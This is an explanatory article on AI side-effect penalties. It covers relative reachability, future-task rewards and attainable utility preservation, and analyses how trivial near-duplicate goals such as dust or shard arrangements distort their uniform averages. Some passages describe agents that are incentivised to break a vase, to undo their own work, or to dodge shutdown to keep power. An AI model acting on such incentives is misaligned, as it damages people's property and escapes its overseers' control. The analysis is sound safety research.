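# Overcounting of trivial and near-duplicate goals in uniformly weighted side-effect penalties

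## Side-effect penalties that average over possible goals

In AI safety research, a side-effect penalty is an amount subtracted from an artificial agent's reward when its actions reduce, or in some versions merely change, what the agent or somebody else could still achieve afterwards. It is meant to deter damage that the task description doesn't mention. The best-known penalties start from a large set of possible future goals, compute how much harder each has become, and average the results with equal weight. The penalty therefore depends on what counts as a separate goal. A set can contain many goals that differ only in some detail nobody cares about, such as the exact position of a speck of dust, and only a few that involve anything of value. In some cases the trivial goals then determine the size of the penalty, and identifying those cases takes some formal analysis.

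### A room with a vase

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the standard example of a side effect. A robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands on the shortest path. If the robot is rewarded only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over.

Explaining why requires some terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from numerical reward. The program that controls the robot is the agent. At each time step the room is in some state, which might record the positions of the robot and the box and whether the vase is whole. The agent picks an action, such as a step to the left, and the room moves to another state. A reward function assigns a number to each step, say 1 when the box arrives and 0 otherwise. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, a number between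 0 and 1. The agent learns from experience a policy, a rule that picks an action in each state, to maximize the expected total of discounted reward. The value of a state is this expected total when the agent starts there and follows the best policy.

Suppose γ = 0.99, and the robot needs ten steps to cross the room through the vase and twelve to go around it. The short path is worth 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904 and the long one 0.99¹² ≈ 0.886. Nothing else affects the choice, so the robot takes the short path and breaks the vase.

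A designer who foresees that the robot might break the vase can add a penalty for it. But as Amodei and colleagues pointed out, the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and it may not be feasible to identify and penalize every disruption. In practice, designers watch the agent misbehave, fix the reward function and watch again. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, called this process tedious and noted that it doesn't protect against harms the designer neither foresaw nor observed.

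A general remedy needs a general notion of side effect. Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, described a side effect as a disruption of the agent's environment that is unnecessary for its objective. The word "unnecessary" matters because making an omelette requires breaking eggs, and a flat ban on irreversible actions would forbid the omelette however much anyone wanted it. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability*, therefore chose a penalty over a ban. With the right scale, a penalty outweighs the small gain from walking through the vase but not the large gain from making the omelette. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, call such penalties "impact regularizers".

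### Reachability, averaged over states

The 2018 paper measures damage by what the agent can no longer bring about. Let R(s; x) be the reachability of state x from state s. In the simplest version, R(s; x) is the highest probability, over all policies, of ever getting from s to x. In a deterministic environment, this is 1 if x can be reached from s and 0 if not. In the discounted version, R(s; x) is the largest expected value of γᴺ, where N is the number of steps to x, so a state three steps away has reachability γ³ and an unreachable one has 0. The discounted reachability equals the value of s for an agent whose only reward is 1 for arriving at x, so each state x is treated as a goal.

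The relative reachability penalty is then

d(s; b) = (1/|S|) · Σₓ max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0)

where s is the present state, b is a baseline state for comparison, |S| is the number of states, and the sum runs over all of them. Losses of reachability enter the average and gains count as zero. (The first version of the paper left the sum undivided; the later one divides by |S|.)

The baseline is meant to separate the agent's effects from what would have happened anyway. If b is the starting state, the agent is held responsible for every change in the room. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, a person is about to eat sushi from a conveyor belt, and this baseline gives the agent a reason to take the sushi away. The inaction baseline, the state that would have resulted if the agent had never acted, removes that incentive but can create another. An agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from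 the belt may collect the reward and then put the vase back, so that it breaks as it would have without the agent. A stepwise version compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, but it can miss delayed damage. Flo's summary for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of research in the field, described a trade-off between penalising delayed effects and avoiding giving the agent an incentive to undo its own work. The near-duplicate problem can arise under any of these baselines.

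Krakovna and colleagues consider a room with two vases and no task. The four possible states are both vases whole, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. With both vases whole, the agent can reach all four. Once it breaks the first vase, it can reach only two, so the undiscounted penalty is 2/4. (With discounting it is (1 + γ)/4, slightly less.) Breaking the second vase as well cuts off one more state and raises the penalty to 3/4. The penalty counts many states to produce this increase. If it depended only on whether the agent could return to the start, it would reach its maximum when the first vase broke, and the agent would have no reason to spare the second.

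### Future tasks and auxiliary rewards

The 2020 paper reaches almost the same place by another road. Its premise is that side effects matter because someone may want the agent to do something else in the same environment later, and nobody can put flowers in a broken vase. So the agent earns an extra reward for the options it keeps open. After the present task comes an unknown future task i, drawn with probability F(i), which pays 1 for reaching a particular goal state and 0 otherwise. In its basic form the extra reward in state s is

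β · D(s) · Σᵢ F(i) · Vᵢ(s)

Here Vᵢ(s) is the value of s for task i, which is the discounted reachability of that task's goal state. The number β sets how much the future matters. D(s) is 1 once the present task has ended and 1 − γ before that, because Krakovna and colleagues interpret 1 − γ as the chance that the task ends at any given step. They set F(i) = 1/|S|, which makes every state an equally likely goal.

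This basic form again gives the agent a reason to grab the sushi, so the method adds a baseline. In environments without chance, the baseline replaces Vᵢ(s) with the smaller of Vᵢ(s) and Vᵢ(b), so the agent gets no credit for keeping open a goal that would have closed anyway. What the agent keeps and what it loses now add up to Vᵢ(b), which its choices do not affect. Rewarding what it keeps is therefore equivalent to penalising what it loses, and the method has the same incentives as relative reachability. In the two-vase room with one vase broken, the average kept is (γ + γ²)/4 and the average lost is (1 + γ)/4. They add up to (1 + γ)²/4, the average value of the undamaged room. In gridworlds, which are small simulated rooms made of squares, this reward prevented side effects that a simple reward for reversibility did not.

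Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced goal states with whole reward functions and called the result attainable utility preservation. The designer supplies a finite set of auxiliary reward functions, which serve only to compute the penalty. For the i-th of them, Qᵢ(s, a) is the best total reward still obtainable after taking action a in state s, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. The penalty is

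penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

and the agent's reward falls by λ · penalty(s, a) / scale(s). The number λ sets the strength, and scale(s) is in the standard case the sum of all the Qᵢ(s, ∅). The absolute value means that gains count as well as losses. Turner and colleagues had shutdown in mind: an agent that dodges being switched off can attain more under nearly every reward function than it could if it were off, and a penalty on losses alone would let that pass.

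### One formula with equal weights

Krakovna and colleagues wrote down a general form that covers both kinds of penalty:

d(s; b) = Σₓ wₓ · f(Vₓ(b) − Vₓ(s))

The sum runs over goals x. Vₓ(s) is the value of state s for goal x, the function f determines which changes count, and wₓ is the weight of the goal. In deterministic environments, the future-task reward also fits this form if we treat its reward for keeping options as a penalty for losing them.

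| Method | Goals | Weight of each goal | Changes that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability | one per state | 1 / number of states | losses |
| Future-task reward | one per state | 1 / number of states | losses |
| Attainable utility preservation | auxiliary reward functions | the same for all | losses and gains |

The general form allows other choices in the third column. Krakovna and colleagues say that people often value being able to reach some states much more than others, and they suggest learning the weights from human feedback. The 2020 paper also leaves learning F to future work.

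Goals with equal weight can also influence the penalty unequally. In attainable utility preservation, an auxiliary reward function whose values reach 10 contributes ten times as much to the sum as an otherwise identical one whose values reach 1, and dividing the whole sum by one common scale does not correct for that. Turner and colleagues drew all their functions from the same range, 0 to 1, which keeps the problem small in their experiments.

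### Goals that belong to other people

So far the goals have been ones the agent itself might pursue. Even a careful agent that considers only its own goals can make things harder for others. For example, a tall robot that plans only for its own return may put the salt on the top shelf, where the next, shorter cook needs longer to get it. *Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022), the source of this example, gives the agent a probability distribution P over value functions V that may belong to other people. The functions may represent different people or uncertainty about what one person wants. When the agent finishes in state s, it receives an extra reward proportional to Σ P(V) · V(s), multiplied by a "caring coefficient". One variant replaces V(s) with the smaller of V(s) and the value of the starting state, so the agent loses reward by leaving people worse off but gains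 none by leaving them better off. When γ = 1, the basic future-task reward is the special case in which the value functions are the agent's own.

A second version uses skills, each with a set of states from which a person can start it. The extra reward is proportional to the probability that the skill someone wants next can start from the state the agent leaves behind. With finitely many equally probable skills, the reward is proportional to the number of skills still usable. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024), in *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*, restate the same formulas for a robot chef in a student kitchen.

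The 2022 paper illustrates the skills version with a locked mail room. Five people, A to E, each have the skill of collecting a package, which requires a key. The agent uses the key first and must then leave it in one of three places, losing 1 unit of reward per step. The nearest is Room 1, which only C and D can enter; the next is Room 2, which everyone but E can enter; the farthest is a common area. With equal probabilities and a caring coefficient of 1, the agent leaves the key in Room 1, and 40 per cent of the skills remain usable. With a coefficient of 5, it leaves the key in Room 2, and 80 per cent remain usable. With a coefficient of 25, it leaves the key in the common area.

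In principle, knowledge about people belongs in the distribution P. In the preprint of *Be Considerate*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) listed as a limitation that they had not tried to explain how an agent would acquire a realistic distribution.

### The case for equal weights

With equal weights, nobody has to list harms or rank goals, and the agent can compute the penalty as it learns about its environment. Krakovna and colleagues criticized some rival methods for relying on state features, measurable properties of the state that somebody has to supply. A uniform distribution over all states also covers harms that nobody foresaw, since it includes the states with an intact vase whether or not anyone thought about vases. Krakovna and colleagues expected simple goals like these to be largely sufficient, because more complicated tasks often break down into them. For example, an agent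 that breaks neither of two vases can still do a task that needs both.

Turner and colleagues also argue from correlations between objectives. Spilt paint hampers every objective that involves a clean factory floor, and a broken machine hampers every objective that needs its products. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue arbitrary objectives will therefore often preserve its ability to pursue the correct one, even if the designer doesn't know what that is. On this view the exact choice of goals should matter little, and in their gridworlds even randomly generated reward functions worked.

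These are good reasons to think that the vase belongs in the average, but they don't settle how much weight it should get. Alamdari and colleagues derive the future-task reward from their own formula by setting P(V) to the sum of F(i) over all tasks i that share the value function V, so two tasks with identical value functions put double weight on it. They also remark that irrelevant features, which nobody wants to control, might influence empowerment, a related measure of an agent's control over its future states.

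Their mail room shows how easily dividing a goal can change the share of usable skills. Person E has one skill there, collecting a package, but a designer could just as well have listed ten, one for each of ten packages. With the key in Room 2, four of the resulting fourteen skills would be usable, or 29 per cent instead of 80, although no person, package or key has moved. If a designer can divide goals at will like this, it is unclear whether "every goal counts once" means anything.

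## How copies of a goal distort a uniform average

One way to avoid an arbitrary list of goals is to use the environment's states as the goals. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, consider this for a measure of human power that adds up how reliably a person could attain each of many possible goals. They warn that a separately specified set of goals can distort the measure, for instance because some goals are "individuated in much more variations than others". They suggest counting each state as one goal in environments where every state has only one possible history. Relative reachability and the future-task reward already work this way.

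With one goal per state, the designer doesn't have to decide how to divide up the goals, but states can be duplicates too. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) notes that people care whether a room is clean, not where each particle of dust lies, so human goals are fewer and coarser than the states of any rich environment. A penalty with one goal per state therefore averages over far more goals than people have. Whether this matters depends on how the extra goals are spread and what happens to them when the agent moves.

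### The weight of a group of states

Suppose people distinguish only a few situations, such as "vase intact" and "vase broken", while the agent's description of the room also records other details. Call a state in the detailed description a microstate, and a group of microstates that people regard as the same situation a macrostate. Let n(m) be the number of microstates in macrostate m. Each microstate has weight 1/|S|, so the macrostate as a whole has weight

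n(m) / |S|

Now let L(m) be the average loss of reachability over the microstates in m, with gains counted as zero. Relative reachability becomes

d(s; b) = Σₘ (n(m)/|S|) · L(m)

This only regroups the original sum, but it allows a comparison with the penalty a designer would get by treating each macrostate as a single goal. For M macrostates, that penalty is (1/M) · Σₘ L(m), where L(m) is now the loss for the macrostate itself. The two penalties agree if every macrostate contains the same number of microstates, so that n(m)/|S| = 1/M (equal counts), and if all the microstates in a macrostate lose as much reachability as the macrostate does (equal losses). The rooms below are imaginary and very simple, and they differ in which of these conditions they meet.

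### Dust that the agent can put back

A room contains a vase and k grains of dust. Each grain lies in one of two places, and the agent can freely move any grain between them. The vase is intact or broken, and nobody can repair it once it breaks. There are 2 · 2ᵏ states, and the vase is intact in half of them.

Without discounting, moving a grain incurs no penalty, because the agent can always move it back. Breaking the vase makes all 2ᵏ states with an intact vase unreachable, so the penalty is 2ᵏ/(2 · 2ᵏ) = 0.5. The penalty is the same with no dust (one state out of two) as with twenty grains (1,048,576 out of 2,097,152), so copies alone don't distort it.

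Discounting changes the numbers but not the conclusion. Suppose moving a grain and breaking the vase each take one step. Most arrangements of the dust are then many steps away, and a distant goal has little value to lose. Averaged over all arrangements, the discounted value is ((1 + γ)/2)ᵏ, and the penalty for breaking the vase is half of that. With γ = 0.99, the penalty is 0.476 for ten grains and 0.303 for a hundred. Moving one grain is now penalized too, since half of all goals end up one step farther off, but its penalty is always 1 − γ times the penalty for breaking the vase, here a hundredth. That ratio doesn't depend on the number of grains, and it stays the same if the designer scales up the penalty to make up for the shrinkage.

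### Dust that stays disturbed

Real dust does not return exactly to where it was, so we can model each grain as settled at first and permanently disturbed once the agent brushes past it. The room has the same number of states as before, and the agent can initially reach all of them.

Disturbing one grain rules out every state in which that grain is settled. That is half of all states, so without discounting the penalty is 0.5. Breaking the vase has the same penalty because the vase also has two conditions and a one-way change between them. Discounting shrinks both penalties by the same factor. Each further disturbed grain halves the number of states still reachable, so the undiscounted penalty after j grains is 1 − 2⁻ʲ. After ten grains it is 1 − 1/1,024, or about 0.999. Breaking the vase then raises it to 1 − 1/2,048, an increase of about 0.0005.

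Each side still has 2ᵏ microstates, but the losses within each macrostate are unequal. By the time the agent reaches the vase, the dust has already put 1,023 of the 1,024 states with an intact vase out of reach, so breaking the vase can only make the one remaining state unreachable.

A vase that breaks before any dust moves adds the full 0.5 to the penalty, but the total is the same whatever the order of events, and an agent that plans ahead compares totals. Suppose the robot has to carry a box across the room, in ten steps through the vase or twelve around it, and every step disturbs one new grain of dust. The short route ends with ten disturbed grains and a broken vase, for a penalty of 1 − 2⁻¹¹ ≈ 0.99951. The long route ends with twelve disturbed grains and an intact vase, for a penalty of 1 − 2⁻¹² ≈ 0.99976. The long route has the higher penalty because two extra disturbed grains count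 for more than a broken vase.

### One intact vase and many arrangements of shards

In the dusty rooms each macrostate had the same number of copies. Breakage usually makes the numbers unequal, because there are many more ways for a vase to be in pieces than to be whole. Suppose the discount factor is 0.95, and there is one state with the vase intact and 99 states that differ only in how the shards lie. From the intact vase, the agent needs two steps to reach any of the 99 arrangements, one to smash the vase and one to push the shards into place. From the freshly smashed vase, it needs only the second step.

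Begin with the basic future-task reward, which has no baseline. Its average over the 100 goals is

- with the vase intact: (1 + 99 · 0.95²)/100 ≈ 0.9035
- after smashing: (0 + 99 · 0.95)/100 = 0.9405

The agent gets more reward for keeping options open if it smashes the vase, because smashing makes one goal unreachable but brings the agent one step closer to 99 others. (The heap of shards isn't itself among the goals. If it were, the averages would be 0.9039 with the vase intact and 0.9411 with it smashed.) With n arrangements of shards, smashing earns more of this reward when nγ(1 − γ) > 1. That requires at least 22 arrangements for γ = 0.95 and at least 102 for γ = 0.99.

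An example in the 2020 paper has nearly the same threshold. Krakovna and colleagues consider a two-state world in which an agent that does nothing moves permanently from one state to the other. They show that the basic reward gives the agent a reason to resist this change unless the later state's weight is more than 1/(1 − γ) times the earlier one's, a factor of 20 for γ = 0.95. They note that most distributions of future tasks are not so lopsided. But a uniform distribution gives that much weight to a macrostate with a few dozen microstates, even if nobody intends it.

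With a baseline, the agent gets no credit for coming closer to the shards. Each of the 99 arrangements counts for 0.9025 whether or not the vase is whole, so the only loss is the intact vase, which has a value of 1 and a weight of 1/100. Smashing now carries a penalty, but only of 0.01. With a million arrangements of shards, the penalty would be about a millionth.

This qualifies a claim in the same paper, that its method penalises every side effect that the reversibility reward penalises. The reversibility reward is an older method that rewards the agent for keeping the starting state within reach. Krakovna and colleagues note that it amounts to a future-task reward with one goal, the starting state, and that a uniform distribution over all states includes this goal. Their claim is right about the sign of the penalty but not its size. When the vase in the shards example breaks, the reversibility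 reward falls from 1 to 0, while the uniform average falls by 0.01. The older method therefore penalises breaking this vase a hundred times more strongly, even though it gives the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking two.

Uneven counts can also exaggerate a harmless change. Suppose a sheet of waste paper can lie in 99 positions on a desk, and the agent can burn it, which leaves only one state. Without discounting, the penalty for burning it is 0.99, which would strongly discourage the agent from clearing the desk.

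### Why a larger coefficient does not help

A designer who notices that the vase hardly counts might multiply the penalty by a larger number. The penalty enters the agent's reward as −β · d, where the coefficient β sets its strength, and β multiplies the dust and the vase alike. The consequences are easy to work out for the robot with the box. Let it earn 1 for delivery, let the penalty fall due once, on delivery, and let γ be 0.99 for the task and reachability be undiscounted. A route of N steps that ends with penalty d is worth

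0.99ᴺ · (1 − β · d)

and standing still is worth 0. The robot compares the ten steps through the vase with the twelve steps around it.

| Dust on the floor | Penalty d, through the vase | Penalty d, around the vase | β for which the robot goes around |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0 | any above 0.04 |
| the same ten grains on either route | 0.99951 | 0.99902 | 0.977 to 1.001 |
| one new grain per step | 0.99951 | 0.99976 | none |

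On a bare floor, almost any coefficient β makes the robot walk around the vase. If both routes disturb the same ten grains, the robot avoids the vase only when β is between 0.977 and 1.001. Below that range, the two steps saved by walking through the vase outweigh the small difference in penalty. Above it, even the careful route has negative value, so the robot stays where it is. If every step disturbs a new grain, no β works, because the robot walks through the vase for any β up to about 1.0005 and doesn't move at all beyond that.

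The shards example also leaves little room to adjust β. On a bare floor, β must be about 2 instead of 0.04 before the robot goes around a vase with 99 arrangements of shards. A β this large is a problem only if something else in the room also carries a penalty. Irreversibly disturbing one grain of dust carries a penalty of 0.5, fifty times the vase's, and with β = 2 it cancels the whole reward for the task. If the robot must disturb that grain on either route, the workable values of β run from 1.33 to 2. With 999 arrangements of shards, they run from 1.90 to 2.

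The 2020 paper's rule is to set β to the highest value that still lets the agent complete its task. This is sensible when both routes disturb the same things, since the workable values then lie just below the point at which the agent gives up. When the safer route disturbs more dust, the rule still ensures that the agent gets the box across, but in the dusty room the agent does so by going through the vase. A conference reviewer of the paper by Krakovna and colleagues had the opposite worry, that the agent might never use eggs for breakfast because it could need them for a cake later, and asked whether it would end up in "analysis paralysis". The rule for β guards against this when one egg is at stake. But when every step has an irreversible effect on something, any coefficient large enough to matter brings the agent close to paralysis.

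### A related result about empowerment

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a similar reversal for a different measure, empowerment, which is the amount of information, in bits, that an agent's actions can convey to its future states. In a deterministic environment with full observation, empowerment reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of courses of events the agent can bring about. In their example, a robot assists a human who has one of four possible goals. The robot can let the human's goal-directed actions take effect, or it can block them and activate a board of seven useless on/off switches.

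At each of three steps, the switchboard offers the human eight choices (flip one of the seven switches, or none), which makes 8³ = 512 courses of events, or 9 bits. If the goal actions work, the human can reach one of four goals at one of three steps or reach none, which makes 13 courses of events, or about 3.7 bits. A robot that maximises the human's empowerment therefore chooses the switchboard, even though it prevents the human from attaining any goal and the alternative would let them attain any of the four with certainty. The margin grows without limit as the number of switches or steps increases.

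The theorem does not apply directly to an average of losses, because empowerment is the logarithm of a count and the robot in this case tries to increase it. But both measures count outcomes whether or not anyone could want them. Under a side-effect penalty, the same switches would do no harm if they were easy to flip back, like dust that the agent can put back, but they do cause harm when the robot tries to increase empowerment.

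### The gridworld experiments of 2020

None of this showed up in tests of these penalties. Krakovna and colleagues ran the fullest tests of the future-task reward in 2020, on five gridworlds. In each, the agent can move in four directions or stay put, and it earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal, such as collecting a coin.

- **Sushi**: this is the conveyor-belt example. The agent can reach its goal without touching the dish, and the undesired behaviour is to take the dish off the belt.
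- **Vase**: a vase stands on the shortest path to the goal, and a longer path goes around it.
- **Box**: a box blocks the way. The shortest path pushes it down into a corner, where it stays for ever. A slightly longer path pushes it to the right, from where the agent can push it back, although the agent then ends up on the other side of it.
- **Soko-coin-2 and Soko-coin-3**: the agent collects two or three coins among as many boxes. It can save time by pushing boxes into positions from which it cannot recover them. The coins vanish when the agent takes them, so the task itself requires irreversible changes.

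The agents learned by Q-learning, which estimates from experience how much reward each action will eventually bring. Krakovna and colleagues compared agents with no extra reward, with the reversibility reward, and with the future-task reward, which they tested with and without a baseline. The exact version of the future-task reward stored a separate value for every pair of current state and goal state. The approximate version trained a small neural network, a universal value function approximator, to estimate the value from the two states. For each agent, they tried eight values of β between 0.3 and 1,000 and kept the highest at which the agent still earned the full task reward, or at least 90 per cent of it for the approximate version.

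The table gives the average number of undesired behaviours per episode over the last 1,000 episodes of training, with 10 random seeds for the exact agents and 50 for the approximate ones.

| Gridworld | No extra reward | Reversibility reward | Future tasks, exact, no baseline | Future tasks, exact, with baseline | Future tasks, approximate, no baseline | Future tasks, approximate, with baseline |
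|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi (interference) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.64 ± 0.07 | 0.05 ± 0.01 |
| Vase | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 ± 0.05 | 0.12 ± 0.05 |
| Box | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.22 ± 0.06 | 0.22 ± 0.06 |
| Soko-coin-2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.53 ± 0.09 | 0.53 ± 0.09 |
| Soko-coin-3 | 3 | 3 | – | – | 1.04 ± 0.12 | 1.04 ± 0.12 |

The exact method with a baseline made no mistakes on the four gridworlds where it could run, but it ran out of memory on Soko-coin-3. The approximate version was less reliable and caused about one side effect per episode on Soko-coin-3, a third as many as the agent without any extra reward. The reversibility reward failed wherever the task ruled out a return to the start, because the agent then lost no further reward by pushing boxes into corners.

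These results support the idea that a broad set of goals can stand in for a list of harms, but they are weak evidence about near-duplicate goals, because the states of these worlds record only the position of the agent and the condition of a few objects. The Box world comes from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), where no grid is larger than 10 by 10 and each cell is empty or holds a wall or some other object. According to the documentation of a later port, MASA's *Sokoban*, a state consists of two coordinates for the agent and two for the box on a 6 by 6 map, which gives 6⁴ = 1,296 combinations. Since the outer ring of the map is wall, the agent and the box can each occupy at most 16 squares and cannot share one, so no more than 240 of the combinations can occur. The 2020 code may count its states differently, but the objects are the same. The room has no incidental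 details such as dust, so nearly every difference between two states is in the position of the box or the agent.

The agent's own position is a trivial detail of a sort, but a harmless one. In the Vase world it is like dust that the agent can put back, because the agent can return to any square it leaves. Apart from the vase's own square, the agent can stand on the same squares whether the vase is whole or broken. There are therefore almost as many states with the vase whole as with it broken, and breaking the vase puts about half of all states out of reach. The coins in Soko-coin are closer to dust that stays disturbed, since each coin the agent takes halves the number of states it can still reach. But there are only two or three coins, and every successful route collects them all. About a quarter of the states remain reachable after two coins, so the boxes still have plenty of weight in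 the average.

Counting states is necessary in the Box world, and it works well there. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018), a later version of the paper that introduced relative reachability, had already tested that penalty in this world. Pushing the box into the corner rules out all states with the box anywhere else, and pushing it to the right rules out far fewer. With relative reachability, the agent came close to the best possible score for every baseline tested. A penalty that depended only on whether the agent could return to the baseline state scored 0 for every baseline, since both ways of moving the box make returning impossible. The number of lost states measures the damage fairly well here because almost every lost state is a position of the box that somebody might want.

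A test with many irrelevant details would also have been hard to run. The 2018 paper says that the exact penalty isn't tractable beyond gridworlds, because it needs a reachability value for every pair of states. The port has 1,296 states, which make about 1.7 million pairs. Adding ten grains of dust with two positions each would multiply the states by 1,024 and the pairs by about a million, to about 1.8 trillion. The details that create near-duplicate goals also increase the memory needed, so worlds small enough for the exact method tend to be ones where the problem cannot arise.

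The approximate version escapes this limit by sampling. Its reward uses 10 possible future tasks at a time, and its network trains at each step on 10 goal states drawn from a store of 100 states that the agent has encountered. When the agent meets a state that isn't in the store, that state replaces a random stored one with probability 0.01. A store of 100 states can cover much of a small gridworld, but not a room with one intact vase and thousands of arrangements of shards. Because the store has no duplicates, it holds the intact vase at most once, however often the agent sees it. Even when the store does hold it, nine out of ten samples of 10 goals include no goal that requires the vase to be whole.

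One reviewer of the 2020 paper noticed part of this problem. They wrote that a robot walking through a museum would need a future task for every statue to avoid them all, and suggested that a reward for reversibility covers such cases more easily. Another reviewer wrote that it was hard to tell from such simple gridworlds whether the method would work in more complex environments, but considered this a minor weakness because they saw the paper's main contribution as its conceptual analysis.

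## Random reward functions as the set of goals

The rooms so far had one goal per state, so every arrangement of dust was a separate goal. Attainable utility preservation uses reward functions instead, and a designer with no particular goals in mind can generate them at random. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), describes the hope that preserving the agent's ability to pursue these goals will also preserve its ability to pursue the correct one. A random reward function gives every state some value, so an agent that loses one state can usually get reward from another. This could stop the dust from dominating the penalty, but it could also make the penalty for breaking the vase too small to notice.

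### The dispute about air molecules

Researchers argued about this in 2019 on the forum LessWrong, under the heading *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*. ("Impact measure" is another name for a side-effect penalty.) Krakovna's top concern was irrelevant factors. She expected that heat, air currents and the positions of molecules would dominate such a penalty in the real world, and that random reward functions would mostly end up "rewarding specific configurations of air molecules". Daniel Filan had a similar worry, because any computer that does something important warms the air, which changes the weather and eventually who meets whom. He found it hard to see how a penalty could work unless the agent described the world much as people do when they judge it, and suspected that supplying this description would take about as much human input as teaching the agent human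 values.

Turner replied that attainable utility concerns what an agent can still do, not how much the state differs. The version he had in mind for the real world scored the agent's observations, and he said that different arrangements of air molecules alone would not influence its behaviour. He compared rotating a distant shell of the universe that nobody can ever reach with the far more harmful choice of ruining the Earth except for what the person choosing needs to survive. Relative reachability gives the rotation the highest possible penalty even though it harms nobody, because every state the agent could otherwise have reached had the shell in its old position. Turner also expected the values of very different goals to rise and fall together, since most goals become easier with more power and harder with less. If so, even a random set of reward functions would register a large change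 in power.

Rohin Shah, who also took part, separated two claims in this. One is a theory of why people mind some changes and not others, and it refers to what people really want. The other is a method, which has to use substitute functions because nobody can write down what people really want. The example of the shell supports the theory. It supports the method only if random functions respond to the two choices as real wants do, and we can calculate whether they do. (Krakovna later traced much of the disagreement to how finely the agent's description divides the world.)

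### The best of N random rewards

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. The agent can reach N states and stay in any of them, and γ is so close to 1 that the time spent travelling hardly matters. The agent will then go to the best of the N states and stay there, so its average reward per step is the largest of N random numbers. The chance that all of them lie below x is xᴺ, and the expected value of the largest is

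∫₀¹ (1 − xᴺ) dx = N/(N + 1)

This is 1/2 for one state and 2/3 for two. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) use the same two numbers in an example in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They define an agent's power, roughly, as the average reward it can expect from its future under randomly drawn reward functions. They prove that power never exceeds the expected best reward over all states, and equals it if the agent can reach every state in one step and stay there.

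If an action reduces the number of reachable states from N to n, the expected loss is

N/(N + 1) − n/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 1) − 1/(N + 1)

When an action halves the number of reachable states from N to N/2, the penalty is N/((N + 1)(N + 2)), which is 0.167 for N = 2 and 0.0005 for N = 2,000. Breaking the vase and permanently disturbing one grain of dust each halve the number of reachable states, so both have the same small penalty.

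The table compares this with relative reachability, without discounting, in a room with a vase and ten grains of dust that stay disturbed.

| States still reachable | Relative reachability penalty | Expected loss under random rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,024 | 0.5 | 0.0005 |
| 64 | 0.969 | 0.015 |
| 8 | 0.996 | 0.111 |
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.9995 | 0.4995 |

Unlike relative reachability, which penalizes the first losses most, random rewards penalize the last losses most. In a world with a million states, the agent would have to lose access to all but nine before its expected reward fell by a tenth, so an ordinary side effect incurs almost no penalty.

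They also don't change which of two routes gets the higher penalty. In this room, both penalties depend only on how many states remain, so they rank all outcomes in the same order. The careful route around the vase therefore still has the higher penalty when every step disturbs a new grain.

Krakovna was right about what random functions reward. With 1,000 arrangements of dust for each condition of the vase, on average only 1/1,999 of the variation in such a function depends on whether the vase is broken. The rest depends on the dust. But the dust needn't produce a large penalty, because an agent that loses its favourite arrangement nearly always has another that is almost as good. Half of the functions have their best state among those with an intact vase. Breaking the vase lowers the highest reward available under these functions by 0.001 on average, and doesn't lower it under the others.

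Turner was right about the distant shell. Rotating it replaces the N states the agent could have reached with N different ones. The expected best reward is the same in both sets, and the average absolute difference between the two best rewards is 2N/((N + 1)(2N + 1)), again about 0.0005 for N = 2,000. The same applies to Filan's warm air. If every action leads to arrangements of air that no other action could have produced, relative reachability gives every action a large penalty, while random rewards give almost none.

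The penalty for ruining the Earth is about 1/n, where n is the number of states still reachable afterwards. If a state records the positions of air molecules, n is enormous even for a ruined planet, so the penalty is close to zero. Turner's example works for reward functions that depend on the Earth's condition, but functions that assign each state an independent random number hardly depend on it.

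He also gave the example of reward functions that score the pixels of the agent's camera image. An agent that loses reward for yellow pixels can look away from a wall painted yellow, so the paint barely changes how much reward it can attain. This avoids an excessive penalty for painting a wall, but the agent can also look away from a broken vase, so the penalty for breaking one could be too small.

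Random rewards also create a problem that relative reachability did not have. Under undiscounted relative reachability, the penalty for breaking the vase stayed at 0.5 however many grains of dust the room contained, provided the agent could put them back. Under random rewards, the penalty is 0.167 in a bare room and 0.0005 in a room with ten such grains, although the agent can still produce every arrangement of the dust.

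These figures depend on the assumptions, some more than others. Uniform rewards cannot exceed 1, and with thousands of states the best available reward is always close to 1. If the rewards instead follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the best of 2,000 averages about 3.43 and the best of 1,000 about 3.24, so breaking the vase reduces the attainable reward by nearly 6 per cent. But permanently disturbing a grain of dust reduces it by the same amount.

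Distance to the best state also matters when γ is below 1. If that state is one step farther away and the agent earns an average reward of 1/2 on the extra step, it loses (1 − γ)/2, or 0.002 for γ = 0.996. With 2,000 states, that is four times the loss from breaking the vase.

One participant in the LessWrong discussion had reached a similar view of the method without the arithmetic. To them, the method seemed to aim only at preventing catastrophic side effects, so an AI system that relied on it alone for safety could not safely do ordinary jobs such as inventing a better widget.

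### Random rewards in five gridworlds

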